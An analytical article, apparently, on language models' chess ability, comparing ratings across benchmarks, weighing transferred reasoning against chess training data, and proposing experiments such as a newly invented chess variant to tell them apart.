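Among the strongest models, legality explains little of the difference in rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both at high effort, have the same legal-move rate in the Lichess-scale table, 99.7%, but Gemini is rated 2178 and GPT-5.4 is rated 1148. *ChessBench* also rates Gemini above GPT-5.4, although Gemini has lower coherence. Gemini seems to be better at judging moves, and a list of legal moves wouldn't give GPT-5.4 that ability.

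The article concludes that the models' design is at fault, since they have already read vast amounts of chess. But Schultz and colleagues trained a network with the Gemini architecture on games, and it updated the board correctly 99.6% of the time, even in randomly generated positions. This result conflicts with the article's conclusion because it shows that the architecture can learn to track a chessboard if the training teaches it.

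### One model, several ratings

GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1587 in the Lichess-scale table. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated its rating at 2071 when they tested it as a comparison for their own system, Queen. They also tested two other models from the table, again at high effort.

| Model | Rating in the Queen paper | Rating in the Lichess-scale table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 2178 | 23 |
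| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 1587 | 484 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 735 | 1,087 |

The difference in rating scales can't be the main cause. The table uses Lichess classical ratings, while Bhaskar and colleagues compare their results with Lichess blitz ratings. But switching scales should change all three models' ratings by broadly similar amounts, and Gemini's hardly changed.

Chance isn't enough to explain the gap between the ratings either. In the Queen paper, each model played four games against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2071 would average about 7.5 points over those 32 games, and a player rated 1587 would average about one.

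The choice of opponents probably affects the ratings. Nearly all of the 7.5 points would come from the three weakest engines, two of which were versions of Stockfish limited to examining 10 or 100 positions per move. The opponents in the table are instead a stronger engine, a random player, other language models and networks that imitate human players. An Elo rating reduces strength to a single number, so a model that does unusually well against one kind of opponent will get different ratings against different sets of opponents.

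Changing the prompt can also help one model much more than another. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, instead of making the model ask for them, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, while Grok 3 Mini's rose only from 61.7% to 71.7%. Giving the position in FEN instead of as a drawing raised o4-mini's score to 95.0% and Grok's to 63.3%. Each score comes from 30 games, so the smaller changes could be chance, but the large ones for o4-mini probably aren't.

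The table's prompt includes the position in FEN, a drawing of the board, the moves so far and any earlier reasoning by the model. A model loses the game if it makes a second illegal attempt at the same move. If Sol and Luna perform poorly with that format and Gemini performs well, the ratings would differ in this way. Running all three models with both prompts against the same opponents would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the prompts.

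Even the order of two models can change from one test to another. GPT-5.4 is far ahead of GPT-5.5 in the Lichess-scale table, but GPT-5.5 leads 1119 to 1029 in *ChessBench*. Kolasani and colleagues rated o3 at low effort at only 758, on a separate scale based on an engine calibrated to Chess.com. Comparing models within one test is therefore much safer than comparing them across two, and a small lead should be confirmed with another prompt.

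### Transferred reasoning or chess in the training

The strongest evidence for transfer is that the same model plays much better when it reasons. Models' results in *LLM Chess* also correlate moderately with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a difficult programming test. Kelly cites Gemini's written thoughts about piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and attributes its play to pattern recognition and "intuition".

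This evidence shows that models use reasoning to choose moves, but it doesn't show where they learned to reason about chess. If a developer had rewarded a model for solving chess problems, the benefit would also appear mainly when the model reasoned. The correlation doesn't show this either, because a developer that trains heavily on programming may also train heavily on games. And a model's written reasoning about king safety may have little effect on its move, as Dionisopoulos and colleagues found with one of their chess models.

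Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the case for the other explanation. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, suggests a rough formula for where a model will be unusually capable:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The terms have no units, so the formula is only a way of thinking. Because the formula multiplies the terms, a very low value for any one of them can prevent a spike. A program can easily check chess moves, and recorded games are plentiful, but playing chess has little economic value for a general model, so much depends on whether someone at the company decides to work on chess. Public chess leaderboards give developers a reason to do so.

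Karpathy's example is the improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In the transcript of his talk (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026), he attributes it to a huge amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add to pre-training, citing public information he saw on the internet. The written summary, which a language model wrote and Karpathy read before posting, gives the extra chess data only as a possible cause.

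The cautious version fits the evidence better. OpenAI's disclosure about the chess games in GPT-4's pre-training data doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 was trained on fewer. Whether GPT-4 plays better than GPT-3.5 also depends on which models one compares, since the completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays much better than GPT-4. OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct after GPT-4, so it may have been trained on the same games.

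Recent progress has been uneven, as one would expect from Karpathy's argument. In the Lichess-scale table, Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 345, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reaches 1963 at high effort. GPT-5.5 gets no higher than 523 at any effort level, while GPT-6 Astra reaches 1996. Jumps this large might mean that Google and OpenAI added chess to their models' training.

But general progress could also produce a jump. A model that updates the board correctly 95% of the time will get a ten-move line right 60% of the time, while one that does so 99% of the time will get it right 90% of the time. A small improvement in each step can therefore make long analysis useful quite suddenly. The table's prompt may also partly explain GPT-5.5's low ratings, since the model did much better in *ChessBench*.

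The companies' public statements don't settle whether their general models were trained on chess. Google's August 2025 post said general models aren't built to specialise in any particular game, but a broad training mixture could still include some chess. Before Gemini's release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it combined strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the abilities of language models, according to PC Gamer's *Google believes the key to beating ChatGPT is to drop its all-conquering gaming AI into the algorithm*. That remark is about methods and doesn't mention chess data.

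Schultz and colleagues show that Google at least has a suitable method, and they saw no fundamental obstacle to giving a larger model both this ability and ordinary language. But their model was a separate research model, so it isn't evidence of what is in Gemini's training data. OpenAI's statement about GPT-4 doesn't cover the company's reasoning models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the full training mixtures of their current models, so outsiders can't measure how much chess they contain.

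Both explanations may be partly right. Any model trained on a large share of the web has some chess in its training data, and reasoning can help it use that chess better. The case of R1 suggests that reasoning doesn't make up for weak chess knowledge. It is still unclear whether the best models got their chess knowledge from ordinary web text or from chess data their developers deliberately added.

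### From games to mathematics

There is better evidence for transfer in the opposite direction, from games to general reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play on three simple games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker). The model played both sides, reasoned before each move, and received a reward only for the result of the game.

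The average reward can differ between the two sides of a game, for example because moving first helps in tic-tac-toe. The team therefore kept a separate baseline for each side of each game. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss −1, and the model averages 0.4 when it moves first and −0.4 when it moves second. Subtracting these baselines gives a win an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without separate baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

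After 400 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge had risen from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 9.6% to 19.7%. None of the games contained problems from these tests. Self-play also worked better than training against fixed opponents, which the model could learn to exploit without developing more general strategies.

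Some of the improvement may come from drawing out abilities the model already had. Qwen base models often do better on mathematics once they start reasoning in the right format, and the games rewarded the model for results it reached by reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 game records from a stronger Qwen model raised the average to 39.7%, achieving more than half of the gain from self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2 points from self-play.

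The result doesn't imply that training on mathematics will produce a good chess player. Qwen had read a great deal of mathematics before it played any games, so it had knowledge to apply when its reasoning habits improved. A model trained to reason about mathematics would need a similar amount of chess knowledge. Transfer can also be narrow. In *ChessArena*, chess training greatly improved results on logic puzzles but barely changed those on contest mathematics.

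### Evidence that would decide the question

A company could help most by disclosing whether its reinforcement learning included chess. If it did not, the gain from reasoning would have to come from training on other tasks. The company would also need to say roughly how many games the earlier training stages included and whether that text contained engine evaluations, which can teach a model more than game records alone.

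Researchers could also run the experiment themselves with an open model such as Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They could pre-train one version with the chess text and one without it, then give copies of each version reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, on chess, or not at all. If training on mathematics and code improved the chess of both versions, that would be strong evidence of transfer. If it helped only the version pre-trained on chess text, reasoning would be bringing out what the model had learned from that text. If only chess practice helped, the strong commercial models would probably have needed it too. Researchers should measure the quality of individual moves, since small models might lose every game even if their play improved.

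Testing commercial models from outside is harder. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions from computer-generated games that began with six random moves by each side. None of the positions appears in any other source, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Five people rated between 1700 and 2400 each tried about 20 puzzles and solved between 40% and 75% of them. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%. A high score could still come from chess training, because a model that has practised chess can use what it learned in positions it has never seen.

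A chess variant would be a better test, because it can reveal differences in training that don't show up in ordinary games. Schultz and colleagues found that their network and the one built by Ruoss and colleagues were almost equal at ordinary chess. At Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, the Schultz network was 70 points stronger, perhaps because it had trained on that variant.

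For language models, the variant would have to be newly invented, for instance by giving the knight a different move, so that no developer could have trained on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 would be a good pair to test. If Gemini's lead of 1,000 points almost disappeared under the new rules, chess training would more likely explain it. If most of the lead remained, it would probably come from more general reasoning.
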